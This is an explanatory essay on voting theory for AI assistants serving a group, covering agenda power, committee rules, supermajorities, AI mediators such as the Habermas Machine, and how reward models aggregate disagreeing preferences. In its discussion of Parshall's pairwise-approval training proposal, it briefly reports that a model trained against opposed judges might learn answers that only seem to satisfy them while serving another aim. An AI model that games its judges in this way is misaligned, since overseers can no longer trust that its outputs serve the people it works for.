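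Unlimited reconsideration protects the members better in theory. Suppose voting ends only when the assistant stops proposing changes or the members reject one. The assistant will keep the office refit if it is in force, and will replace new flats with it. Once lower rents are in force, Omar and Lena will refuse new flats, because accepting them would lead to the office refit, which they like less than lower rents. Starting from repairs, the assistant therefore gets only lower rents, its third choice, but it would get the office refit at once if new flats were the default.

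The grant has to be spent within the year, so the charity can't leave the question open forever. It could approximate open-ended voting by drawing a card after each vote and stopping if it is, say, the ace of spades. Ali and colleagues interpret the open-ended model similarly, with a small chance that voting ends after any round. The members must not know in advance which round will be the last, because enough notice would restore the assistant's power.

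A simpler protection, common in English-speaking parliaments, is to bring the default into the voting last. Whatever survives the earlier votes must then beat the default, so, as Feld and colleagues observe, the setter can do no better than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. With repairs as the default, only lower rents could replace them, no matter what the assistant drafted or how many rounds came first. This is probably the best safeguard for a small board, because it is easy to understand and anyone can check that the final vote took place. But it limits the assistant only within one motion. If the board can take up a new motion the next day, lower rents are then the default, so new flats can pass, and the office can pass the day after that.

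## Rules that keep a decision from being overturned

Most laws stay in force for years, even though cycling majorities could lead legislatures to keep reversing themselves. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so much stability, and suggested that members achieve it by trading votes. Shepsle and Weingast replied that vote trading can't explain it, because nothing enforces the trades. Suppose Lena votes for repairs this year in return for Ruth's promise to support lower rents next year. By then the repairs will be finished, and Ruth will have little reason to keep her word. Lena can't take her to court over the vote, as a firm could over a broken contract.

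Shepsle and Weingast thought the stability came from rules that limit what members can propose. If no one may propose the plan that would win, the existing decision holds, which political scientists call a structure-induced equilibrium. Shepsle and Weingast later distinguished cycles in preferences from cycles in votes in *Why so much stability?* (2012). The charity's members have cyclic preferences under any rules, but their votes cycle only if somebody can always make the next motion.

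### One issue at a time

Shepsle built the theory in 1979 from three features of legislatures. Committees divide the members into smaller groups, jurisdictions give each committee its own subjects, and amendment rules limit how far the full body can change a committee's proposal. A closed rule lets the body only accept or reject the proposal, while a germaneness rule allows amendments on the same subject.

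A germaneness rule can be enough to stop a cycle. Suppose that in a richer year the charity's board sets two amounts, one for repairs and one for cutting rents. The members' favourite budgets are:

| | Repairs | Rent cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Omar | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Lena | £90,000 | £90,000 |

As before, each member prefers budgets that are closer to their favourite on a graph of the two amounts. If the current budget is £50,000 for each purpose, Ruth and Omar would rather have £40,000 for each. Omar and Lena would rather have £30,000 for repairs and £70,000 for rent cuts than £40,000 for each. Ruth and Lena prefer the original budget to this third one, so after three votes the board is back where it started.

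Every step in that cycle changed both amounts. If a motion can change only one, no motion can defeat the original budget. Ruth already has the repairs figure she wants, so she votes with Omar against any increase and with Lena against any cut. Omar already has the rents figure he wants and blocks changes to it in the same way. Starting from any other budget, the board reaches £50,000 for each after one vote on each amount, in either order.

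Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, point out that this procedure always finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there isn't, members probably won't notice that a majority would prefer some other combination. This may partly explain why the procedure works so well in practice, but it creates a problem for an AI assistant. If the assistant showed the board every two-way comparison, it would reveal that Ruth and Omar both prefer £40,000 for each, and they might then want to change the rule.

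The result also depends on members judging each amount separately. Call the two amounts x and y, in tens of thousands of pounds, and a member's favourite amounts a and b. So far, each member has wanted to make (x − a)² + (y − b)² as small as possible. Suppose they instead want to minimise that sum plus (x − a)(y − b). Every extra £10,000 on repairs then makes them want £5,000 less in rent cuts, and vice versa. If the board votes on repairs first and everyone looks ahead, it will spend £50,000 on repairs and £30,000 on rent cuts. If it votes on rents first, the two figures swap.

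*Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* compares this kind of sequential voting with a Kramer–Shepsle equilibrium, in which each amount is the majority's choice given the other. In this example, each amount would be about £37,000. So when issues affect each other, as most budget items do, whoever sets the order of the votes still has some power.

The political scientist Douglas Dion found in 1992 that Shepsle's guarantee of a stable decision is fragile, because it depends on assumptions that real legislatures may not meet. The charity's budget can be overturned if a motion is allowed to change both amounts by just £1,000, because Ruth and Omar will then pass £49,000 for each. A real board would find the strict rule hard to work with, since it also forbids a motion to move £10,000 from repairs to rents.

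### Committees that look ahead

Many committees also have some gatekeeping power, so a proposal on their subject reaches the full body only if they release it. In the simplest version of the theory, a committee releases a proposal whenever it wants a change. Krehbiel, in *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress*, extends the theory to committees that consider what members outside the committee want.

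Suppose Lena is a one-person committee on rents. If she releases a proposal that the board can amend, the result will be £50,000, Omar's favourite, because he is the median member on rents. Whether she should release it depends on the rent cuts already in force.

| Rent cuts in force | Lena doesn't look ahead | Lena looks ahead | Lena looks ahead, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £50,000 | £50,000 | just under £80,000 |
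| £70,000 | £50,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| £120,000 | £50,000 | £120,000 | £90,000 |

At £70,000 Lena would like more, but she keeps the gate shut because opening it would get her less. When members look ahead like this, more decisions hold, including some that nobody likes. All three members think £120,000 is too much, but if the board can amend her proposal, Lena prefers to keep the figure at £120,000. Giving her a veto at the end instead of a gate at the start would work better. The board could then pass slightly more than £60,000, which Lena would accept because it is closer to her preferred £90,000 than £120,000 is.

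In an earlier paper, *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast argued that the power to block bills and make the first proposal is not enough to make a committee powerful. Other members can amend its proposals or use a discharge petition, which in the US House takes a bill away from a committee if a majority of members sign. They argued that committees are powerful because their members usually also help settle the final text with the other chamber, which gives them something like a late veto. Jackman (2016) notes that discharge petitions can be hard to use, but the threat of one still gives the chamber's majority more control over the agenda.

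Ruth and Omar could discharge Lena's committee whenever they liked, so her gate holds only as long as they respect it. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) suggests why they might. A committee has more reason to become expert in its subject if the other members can't rewrite its proposals. If Lena spends a week finding out which tenants are behind on their rent and the others always change her figure to £50,000, she may not bother next time. This is a good reason for a busy board to limit amendments, but it is weaker if an AI assistant can gather the same facts for everyone in an hour.

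### Fighting over the rules

Riker (1980) raised a more basic objection in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*. If a rule determines the result, members who dislike the result have a reason to attack the rule. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". They last longer than a single decision but also depend on what people want.

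Ruth and Omar have such a reason. The board could vote on total spending and on how much more goes to repairs than to rent cuts, instead of voting on each purpose separately. The members' preferred totals are £60,000, £60,000 and £180,000, so the median is £60,000. The median difference is zero, because Ruth wants £40,000 more for repairs, Omar wants £40,000 more for rent cuts, and Lena wants them equal. Voting on one issue at a time now gives £30,000 for each purpose instead of £50,000. Ruth and Omar prefer this, so they would outvote Lena on how to divide the question.

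A third, rather contrived division might unsettle that result too. It uses two mixtures of the amounts: twice the repairs plus the rent cuts, and the repairs minus twice the rent cuts. This leads to £26,000 for repairs and £58,000 for rent cuts, which Omar and Lena prefer to £30,000 for each. But Ruth and Lena prefer the original £50,000 for each to this new outcome. The board now has a cycle over how to divide the question, which Feld and Grofman note is to be expected with three members.

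The stakes in this quarrel are limited. Feld and Grofman prove that with m issues, every division into independent issues gives a result within √m radii of the centre of the yolk, the smallest circle touching every median line. Here the yolk's centre is at about £44,000 for each purpose and its radius is about £20,000, so every result must be within about £29,000 of the centre. Feld and Grofman conclude that members might often do better to accept an unfavourable division than to fight it. I think they're right for a large body, but they also say that the choice matters most in small groups, and on this board it changes total spending by £40,000.

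Shepsle and Weingast accepted that choices among rules could cycle too, but gave reasons why they usually don't. Changing the rules often takes more than a simple majority, people who try and fail may suffer for it, and a new rule normally has to beat the old one. Members may also care about the rules themselves. Grofman and Uhlaner call these attitudes meta-preferences, and think they help explain stability. Omar might refuse to change the rules halfway through a budget because he thinks that would be unfair, even if the change would benefit him.

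Shepsle (2016) treats rules as part of a larger equilibrium, in which people can change or break them but mostly choose not to. An AI assistant can weaken or strengthen that equilibrium. A human chair might talk Ruth and Omar out of changing the rules during a dispute, while an assistant might update a setting when two members ask. But if changing the setting takes all three members, Lena can keep a division that favours her indefinitely.

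Tullock and the economist James Buchanan argued that people who disagree about every policy can still agree unanimously on how to decide, a point that Parshall (2026) applies to AI. The argument is most plausible when nobody knows whom a rule will favour. Before the money arrived, Ruth, Omar and Lena might easily have agreed to vote on each amount separately. Once they know one another's figures, choosing a rule is nearly the same as choosing a budget.

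### Requiring more votes

A body can also make decisions last by requiring more than a simple majority to change them. In a cycle of N plans, every member must oppose at least one of the N steps, because nobody's own ranking goes in a circle. At least 1/N of the members must therefore oppose the same step. If every change needs the support of more than 1 − 1/N of the members, the body can't complete the cycle.

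MacIver (2017) gives this threshold and notes that it rises with the number of options, so no fixed supermajority prevents every cycle. A threshold of exactly two-thirds would not prevent the cycle among repairs, new flats and lower rents, because two-thirds of the charity's board supports each step. On a three-member board, more than two-thirds means all three members.

For a budget, which could take countless values, the majority needed to keep a decision from being overturned depends more on the number of issues than on the number of options. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, calls a policy a d-majority equilibrium if there is no other policy that d or more members prefer to it. If members prefer compromises to extremes in a suitably regular way, such a policy is guaranteed to exist for m issues only if d is more than m/(m + 1) of the members.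 In a parliament of 100, that means 51 votes for one issue, 67 for two, 76 for three and 96 for twenty. These thresholds guarantee that at least one policy can't be overturned, though it may not be the one in force.

These figures cover the worst possible arrangement of members' preferences. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which the average member's favourite policy can't be overturned if doing so takes a 64% majority, however many issues there are. Roughly, members' favourite policies must be concentrated around one centre and become steadily less common away from it, and for any two policies, a flat boundary must separate the members who prefer one from those who prefer the other.

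For example, if many voters' favourite policies are spread evenly over a triangle, the average policy is at its centre. The voters who prefer a rival policy all lie on one side of a straight line, with the centre on the other side. Such a line can cut off at most five-ninths of the triangle, so the rival gets at most about 56% of the votes. This limit rises with the number of issues but never reaches 64%.

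A board of three doesn't meet these conditions. The average of its favourite budgets is £50,000 for each purpose, but two of the three members, or 67%, prefer £40,000 for each. A parliament with two or three tightly disciplined parties may not meet them either, because its members form separate clusters. The result is more useful for an assistant that serves thousands of union or cooperative members with a wide range of views.

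Higher thresholds protect bad decisions as well as good ones. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a decision can change. If all three board members are veto players, they cannot change a budget inside the triangle formed by their favourites, because any change would move it further from at least one favourite. If a funder who wanted £90,000 for repairs and £10,000 for rents also had a veto, the area of budgets that cannot be changed would grow by two-thirds. A funder whose favourite lay inside the triangle would not enlarge that area.

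Supermajorities also change who has power. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that keeps voting on two options until one gets enough votes, while delay hurts everyone. Under simple majority, the median voter determines the result. A higher threshold shifts power to voters with more extreme views. Kwiek doesn't think this is always bad, because simple majority ignores how strongly people feel.

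For the charity's four original plans, the difference between two votes and three is large:

| Plan in force | Two votes can replace it with | Three votes can replace it with |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Lower rents | Nothing |
| New flats | Repairs or the office | Nothing |
| Lower rents | New flats | Nothing |
| Office | Repairs or lower rents | Repairs |

So under unanimity the default wins, whether it is repairs, new flats or lower rents. Unanimity protects only those who like the default, although people often defend it as a protection for minorities. If new flats are the default, Omar can keep them for ever, and Ruth and Lena cannot overrule him, even though they are the majority.

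### An assistant with a decision-maker for each subject

All of these devices have counterparts in AI design. The simplest to set up is dividing authority by subject, which Anthropic's constitution allows. For example, the assistant might follow Ruth on repairs and Lena on rents. It then always has a decision to follow, and nobody else can overturn that decision.

With the favourites above, this assistant would spend £50,000 on repairs and £90,000 on rent cuts. All three members would prefer £60,000 on repairs and £70,000 on rent cuts. Neither Ruth nor Lena would make the change alone, because each would give up her favourite amount on the subject she controls. Dividing authority can therefore produce a stable result that everyone would like to change. The assistant could look for such cases and suggest a trade, but the members would need a way to make the trade binding.

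Someone also has to decide which subject each request belongs to. In the US House, a small office of unelected parliamentarians mostly decides this, according to *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994). When a bill could belong to several committees, the parliamentarians send it to the one whose subject carries the most weight in the bill. Their choice becomes a binding precedent for later bills on the same subject. The published record shows that such precedents extended committees' jurisdictions an average of 18 times a year from 1935 to 1963, which King considers an undercount.

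Members take these decisions seriously. One former staff director told King, "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever." Some committees employ staff known as "border cops" to protect the committee's subjects and look for new ones, and members draft bills with the parliamentarians' methods in mind.

The charity's assistant would do similar work every day. A rent rebate for tenants with leaking roofs could count as either a rent or a repair decision. Lena would probably describe it as a rebate, and Ruth as part of the cost of a roof. If the assistant goes by the wording, members will learn to word requests so that they fall under their own areas. If it follows its earlier decisions, the first few cases may settle the boundary between the areas for years, perhaps before anyone notices that the boundary exists.

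The House's experience is fairly encouraging, since members of both parties praise its parliamentarians as nonpartisan. But the parliamentarians are few, expect to spend most of their careers in the job, and use a rule that others can predict. An assistant should likewise publish its sorting rule and a list of past decisions, and tell all three members whenever a request could fall under two subjects. The board could then decide the doubtful cases itself, including the original grant.

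### An assistant that changes one amount at a time

Another design lets the whole board decide every subject but allows only motions that change one item. If the budget is a list of amounts, a short program can enforce this by comparing the old and new lists and rejecting any motion that changes more than one amount. The program doesn't need a language model, and any member can check it.

Instead of taking motions, the assistant could ask each member for a figure on each item and use the middle one. If members judge the items separately, no member acting alone can gain by misreporting. Lena wants £90,000 for rent cuts, but if she asked for £900,000, the middle figure would still be Omar's £50,000. She could change it only by asking for less than £50,000, which would move it further from what she wants.

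Two members could gain by misreporting together. If Ruth asks for only £40,000 for repairs and Omar asks for only £40,000 for rents, repairs and rents get £40,000 each, which both members prefer. But Ruth does better still if she goes back to £50,000 while Omar stays at £40,000, and the same is true for Omar. If both go back, repairs and rents get £50,000 each. This is the unenforced trade that Shepsle and Weingast described. An assistant that collects the figures privately helps to keep such deals unenforceable, while one that shows each figure as it arrives makes it easier for Ruth and Omar to check on each other.

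Whoever writes the list holds the power in this design. If its lines are "repairs" and "rent cuts", the board spends £100,000, but if they are "total" and "difference", it spends £60,000. A developer who supplies a standard budget template to hundreds of charities might never realise that the template had this effect. Feld and Grofman make a similar point about university departments, which can choose a new colleague by seniority and method or by politics and breadth of interests. They suspect that department members sometimes haggle over procedure because they sense that it matters.

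This design works best for amounts. The four original plans have no middle value, and asking about them one at a time would again make the outcome depend on which vote comes first.

### An assistant that acts only if nobody loses

A third design allows action only when no member would be worse off than under the default. Parshall proposes a related rule for training an AI model. Each of many software agents represents one person's values, which that person sets by comparing pairs of answers and can revise or withdraw. Pairs of agents judge the model's outputs, and training changes the model only if neither agent in the pair is worse off. If the two agents conflict, that pair causes no change to the model.

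Parshall sees these blocked changes as an advantage because they reveal real conflicts that a developer might otherwise settle without telling anyone. This would help a divided board, which needs to know where its members disagree. The proposal also gives the model extra rounds to try again after learning which agent objected. Parshall admits that training a model to satisfy opposed judges could also teach it to find answers that only seem to satisfy them while serving some other aim, and has no full solution.

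However, approval by pairs is much weaker than approval by everyone. On a board of three, any pair is a majority. If Ruth, Omar and Lena each had an agent and a single update could change the whole plan, the agents could take the model round the usual cycle, with a different pair approving each step. Parshall's updates are small and come from many different pairs, so the model might hover near the middle instead of cycling, but requiring each pair to agree doesn't guarantee that it will settle.

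If the charity's assistant asks all three members, it follows the last column of the table above. The members can easily check its work by seeing whether anyone objected. Deciding what counts as an objection is harder. If members only have to say no, each has a veto and can bluff with it. If the assistant estimates for itself who would be worse off, it can overrule a bluff, but it can also overrule a real objection it has misunderstood. For anything expensive, a plain no from a member should probably count as an objection.

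This assistant gives the most power to whoever benefits from the default, and people may not have chosen the default deliberately. The default could come from last year's budget, the way a developer set up the software, or whatever the model did before anyone objected. A member who wants new flats might do better to get them recorded as the starting plan than to argue for them later.

### When doing nothing does harm

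So far, the default has been one of the plans, but in practice it may be something nobody would choose. For example, the charity could lose its grant if it waits for unanimous agreement past the end of the year. All three members would probably accept any of the four plans rather than lose the money, so requiring unanimity no longer favours a particular plan. Instead, it favours whichever member minds losing the grant least, because that member can hold out longest.

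National budgets show how much the choice of default matters. When the US Congress fails to pass its spending bills, the agencies they fund have to stop much of their work. Spain's constitution instead automatically extends the previous year's budget. This does much less damage during a deadlock, but it also lets those who like the old budget delay a new one without losing much. A harsher default puts more pressure on everybody to agree, but does more harm if they don't.

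Circumstances can change while a policy stays the same. Suppose a leaking roof costs £50,000 to repair now and £4,000 more for each month of delay. If Omar blocks the repairs for half a year, the board formally has the same choices, but repairs now cost £74,000 and the tenants have lived with leaks all winter. An assistant that reported only "no change" would leave out the most important part, the harm caused by the delay.

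"Do nothing" is also ambiguous for software that runs the charity's daily business. It might mean that the assistant keeps renewing the insurance, lets it lapse, or stops paying the supplier until the board votes. Any of these could be the setting someone chose when installing the assistant. So the board should write its defaults as instructions for particular cases, such as "renew the insurance at up to £6,000" or "let any other contract end on its normal date".

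Time limits can stop a default from lasting forever, but they give power to whoever benefits when the time runs out. If the board needs unanimity until June and a simple majority after that, Omar and Lena can refuse every compromise until June and then vote to replace repairs with lower rents. If the default expires and a funder chooses instead, the member whose views are closest to the funder's has little reason to agree to anything.

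For urgent matters, a narrow default that prevents damage seems best. The assistant could keep the heating on, pay existing bills and cover a leaking roof, up to a fixed sum, while leaving all four plans open. Even this isn't neutral, since spending £3,000 on tarpaulins helps Ruth's case that the building needs work and leaves less money for Lena's tenants. The members are more likely to agree on the sum and the list of emergencies in the spring, before anyone knows whose roof will leak.

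## Deliberation and machine-written compromises

Agendas, committees and supermajorities restrict the board's choices but leave its members' preferences unchanged. Discussion can change those preferences, and even a small change may end a cycle.

Ruth put lower rents last because they would be hard to reverse. Suppose Lena points out that building new flats would commit the charity for even longer, and Ruth agrees. Ruth now ranks the plans in this order: repairs, office, lower rents, new flats. All three rankings are now single-peaked on a scale from the smallest long-term commitment to the largest: office, repairs, lower rents, new flats. Lower rents beat every other plan, even though the members still have three different favourites.

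The winner depends on who changes their mind. If Omar had moved repairs up to second place instead, repairs would win, and if Lena had moved new flats up to second, new flats would win. Each time, the member who changes their mind gets the plan they used to like least of the three in the cycle. Ruth therefore has a reason to keep quiet if she finds Lena's point convincing.

Discussion can also produce a new option. Suppose somebody suggests buying the run-down house next door, repairing it and letting it cheaply to a family on the waiting list. If all three members rank this second, it beats each of repairs, new flats and lower rents by two votes to one, though it is nobody's favourite. *United for change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) models people who form coalitions around proposals they prefer to the status quo, and gives conditions under which this process finds the proposal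 with the most support. But that proposal can still lose to another in a direct vote.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion moves people towards a common scale. The study used nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. In each poll, a random sample of the public answered a survey and received balanced briefing papers. They then spent a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answered the survey again.

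The measure is S = m/n, where n is the number of participants and m is the size of the largest group whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same ordering of the options. The charity's board starts at 2/3, because one ordering fits both Ruth's and Lena's rankings but none fits all three members'. S rises to 1 when Ruth changes her mind. A cycle becomes less likely as S rises, and is impossible when S is 1.

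S rose by 0.10 on average. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue, a question with a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. S rose more among participants who knew more about the issue at the end (0.15) than among the others (0.05). More participants came to see the options as lying in the same order. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so S didn't rise simply because people settled on the same answer.

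This is good evidence that discussion can give opinions more structure, but only indirect evidence about cycles. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before and after the weekend, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. The winner changed on eight of them, so an assistant that collected the members' rankings before a debate could easily work from the wrong ones.

The results also varied with how much attention an issue had already received. S rose by an average of 0.14 for the seven issues that had received the least attention and 0.12 for three in between, but it didn't rise for the three that had received the most, which included the British monarchy and an Australian republic. List and colleagues expected this because people had already thought about those issues, but that may not be the full explanation. If we adjust S for the number of options, the three prominent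 issues started only slightly closer to a single scale than the obscure ones, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A board can probably hope for more from discussing a new question than from returning to one it has already argued about.

### How the Habermas Machine works

A weekend of discussion is expensive, and busy members may not manage it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five, whose members never talk to one another directly:

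1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates. It is a personalised reward model, so it keeps Ruth's predicted ranking separate from Omar's instead of giving each statement one score.
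4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements to show. The group ranks these, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine writes and selects revised statements, the group ranks them, and everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Language models often write the same thing in slightly different words, so the voting rule has to handle near-copies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that these can change the winner under a Borda count. Without the office plan, the charity's other three plans tie under that count. If the model drafts lower rents twice, and everyone ranks the second version just below the first, lower rents win with 6 points to 5 for new flats and 4 for repairs. Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze method, which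 avoids this problem. But it can also return a winner when the rankings form a cycle, so the cycle could go unnoticed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, largely by the same team, suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, which would also help a board spot a cycle.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a group member who had some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, but the machine wrote its statements in seconds rather than minutes.

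Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original. In a separate test, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it hadn't.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, which grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read one another's opinions didn't converge. Groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from having a mediator of any kind.

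The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. The team found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions, but opinion on Brexit did not move.

### Criticism of consensus as a goal

Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine named after him may work against the free exchange his name evokes if it optimises for consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a statement can report disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

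Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. People may rank a statement highly because they have worked through their differences or because the machine produced wording that nobody minds, and the published tests can't distinguish between the two. Flechtner suggests an index that compares, for each pair of people, how much they agree on the relevant considerations with how much they agree on policy. The index is high when pairs who agree more on the considerations also agree more on policy.

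Flechtner hasn't applied the index to the Habermas Machine. The results so far come from groups of five AI agents, which discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. With detailed instructions, the agents improved on the index by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the human assemblies. They also started with about a third of the humans' diversity of views. These results are a reason to be wary of replacing assembly members with AI agents, but we can't infer much from them about a machine that mediates between people.

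### Agreeable statements and usable ones

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform, a successor to the Habermas Machine, that replaces the group's members with AI agents. Each agent interviews its user and then deliberates on the user's behalf. The agents both write and rank the candidate statements. Users can correct anything their agent does, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase.

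Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing a group statement, using ten deliberations from the platform. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, estimated how often the agents would prefer each statement to a baseline a model wrote in one attempt. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table compares the platform's own method with a single model told to be specific.

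| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT) | Preferred to baseline (Claude) | Actionable (GPT) | Actionable (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Both judges, GPT and Claude, rated the more agreeable statement as less actionable. GPT's ratings showed a large loss of agreement when a statement was specific, while Claude's showed a very small one. No human rated the statements, so the size of the trade-off is still unclear. Some trade-off would make sense, since a statement that names an amount, a date and a person responsible gives people more to object to.

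### Generative social choice

A group may not need to settle on one statement. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model writes statements and a formal rule builds a short list that represents the group proportionally. If 100 people get five statements, each should represent 20 of them. The model looks for a statement that makes the least satisfied member of some group of 20 as satisfied as possible. Those 20 are then set aside, and the search is repeated among the other 80.

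Roughly, the guarantee is that no 20 people could name a missing statement that they would all rate above some level while each rates their own statement on the list below that level. It depends on the model finding such statements and predicting how much each person would like them. Flechtner doubts that models can do this on contested topics. The evidence for that doubt is indirect, because it mostly concerns how models answer surveys themselves, which is a different task from predicting a person's ranking from an opinion they have written.

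Even with perfect predictions, the guarantee covers only who is represented on the list, and the group still has to choose what to do. A list of three statements could include one for each member of the charity's board. If the list had only one statement, only the whole board together would be entitled to it, so the guarantee couldn't decide between repairs, new flats and lower rents. The method seems more useful at the start of a debate, when it could stop whoever drafts the options from leaving out one that a sizeable minority wants.

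### A mediator for a board or a legislature

Suppose the charity's assistant works as a mediator and produces this statement: "Every tenant deserves a safe and affordable home, and we should care for our buildings while planning for people still waiting." Ruth, Omar and Lena could all sincerely endorse it. The charity would still not know whether to go ahead with the roof repairs, because the statement is compatible with repairs, new flats and lower rents.

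A common statement works as an instruction only if it is specific enough for the assistant to act on. Before voting, the board can test this by having the assistant list which of the plans the text would allow. If the text allows more than one, members who approve it still haven't agreed on a plan. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite an agreeable statement to make it more specific. On this board, the model would be choosing the plan by doing so, so the members need to vote on the rewritten text too.

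*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* likewise treats the machine's statements as proposals for people to approve or reject, not as binding policy. It mentions negotiation over the wording of legislation as a more speculative use, and only if all parties agree to it beforehand. A statement of what the group agrees and disagrees on might help a legislature more than a polished compromise, because it identifies what the members still have to vote on.

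The mediator always returns some text, but the vote that follows determines whether the board gets a decision. The mediator also has considerable power over which texts the members see. The Habermas Machine blocked exact duplicates but had no other special mechanism to make its candidates diverse, and it discarded most of them based on predicted votes. If none of the candidates mentioned new flats, Omar could complain in his critique, but by then the board would be discussing somebody else's draft. Members should be able to see all the candidates and add their own.

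Members with opposed interests may not converge. The participants in the UK experiments had no constituents to answer to and nothing to gain from the result, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if they had either. When members are dividing a fixed sum among their own projects, better wording doesn't increase the sum.

The machine also relies on people being sincere. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, but the revised statements gave its opinions a weight of about 36%. A member who already likes the draft might therefore get a better result by criticizing it. Nobody yet knows how well such tactics would work, but legislators would have a strong incentive to try them.

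For large bodies, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes working in stages. With 1,000 people, the machine would look for common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statements at every stage, which is a real advantage, but the seating can affect the result. If every stage followed its majority, 216 people could prevail over the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A mediator that looks for common ground should produce less extreme results, and drawing the seats by lot would make such an arrangement very unlikely.

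## Computing a group choice from cyclic preferences

If Ruth, Omar and Lena can't agree on a text, they can give the assistant their rankings and have it compute a winner. The assistant then needs a voting rule, and different rules give different answers when the rankings form a cycle. Many chat models already contain such a rule, because developers train them on comparisons from people who disagree.

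### The voting rule inside a reward model

The formula that developers usually use to fit a reward model's scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. Written out in full, the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply z is

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

A lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

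When people disagree, the fitted scores rank the replies by Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for feedback from mixed groups, and Halpern and colleagues trace the main step back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Suppose the model predicts that repairs win 60% of their comparisons, but they actually win 67%. Raising the score for repairs would improve the fit, so these can't be the best scores. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, which is its Borda score divided by the number of comparisons. An option with a higher r has a better chance against any given opponent, so it also has a higher predicted share, and the order by r must therefore match the order by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply its own score.

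If Ruth, Omar and Lena each compare every pair of plans equally often, the scores come out at about 0.53 for repairs, 0.17 for lower rents, −0.17 for new flats and −0.53 for the office. This is the same order as the Borda scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. But the model's predictions don't fit the board very well:

| Pair | Members who prefer the first plan | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs or lower rents | 33% | 59% |
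| Lower rents or new flats | 33% | 59% |
| New flats or office | 33% | 59% |
| Repairs or new flats | 67% | 67% |
| Lower rents or office | 67% | 67% |
| Repairs or office | 100% | 74% |

The model gets the majority preference wrong in three of the six pairs. Because the majority preferences form a cycle, any single ranking must get at least one pair wrong, but Lena's gets only one wrong.

The next training stage can magnify these errors. The chat model learns to favour high-scoring replies without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(s × r), where s is the strength of the training, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A model that began recommending each plan a quarter of the time would recommend repairs 39% of the time at strength 1 and 97% at strength 10, though two of the three members prefer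 lower rents to repairs.

Many developers first keep only the majority label for each pair and treat the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many two-way votes they win. In the charity board's votes, repairs and lower rents tie with two wins each, while new flats and the office have one each.

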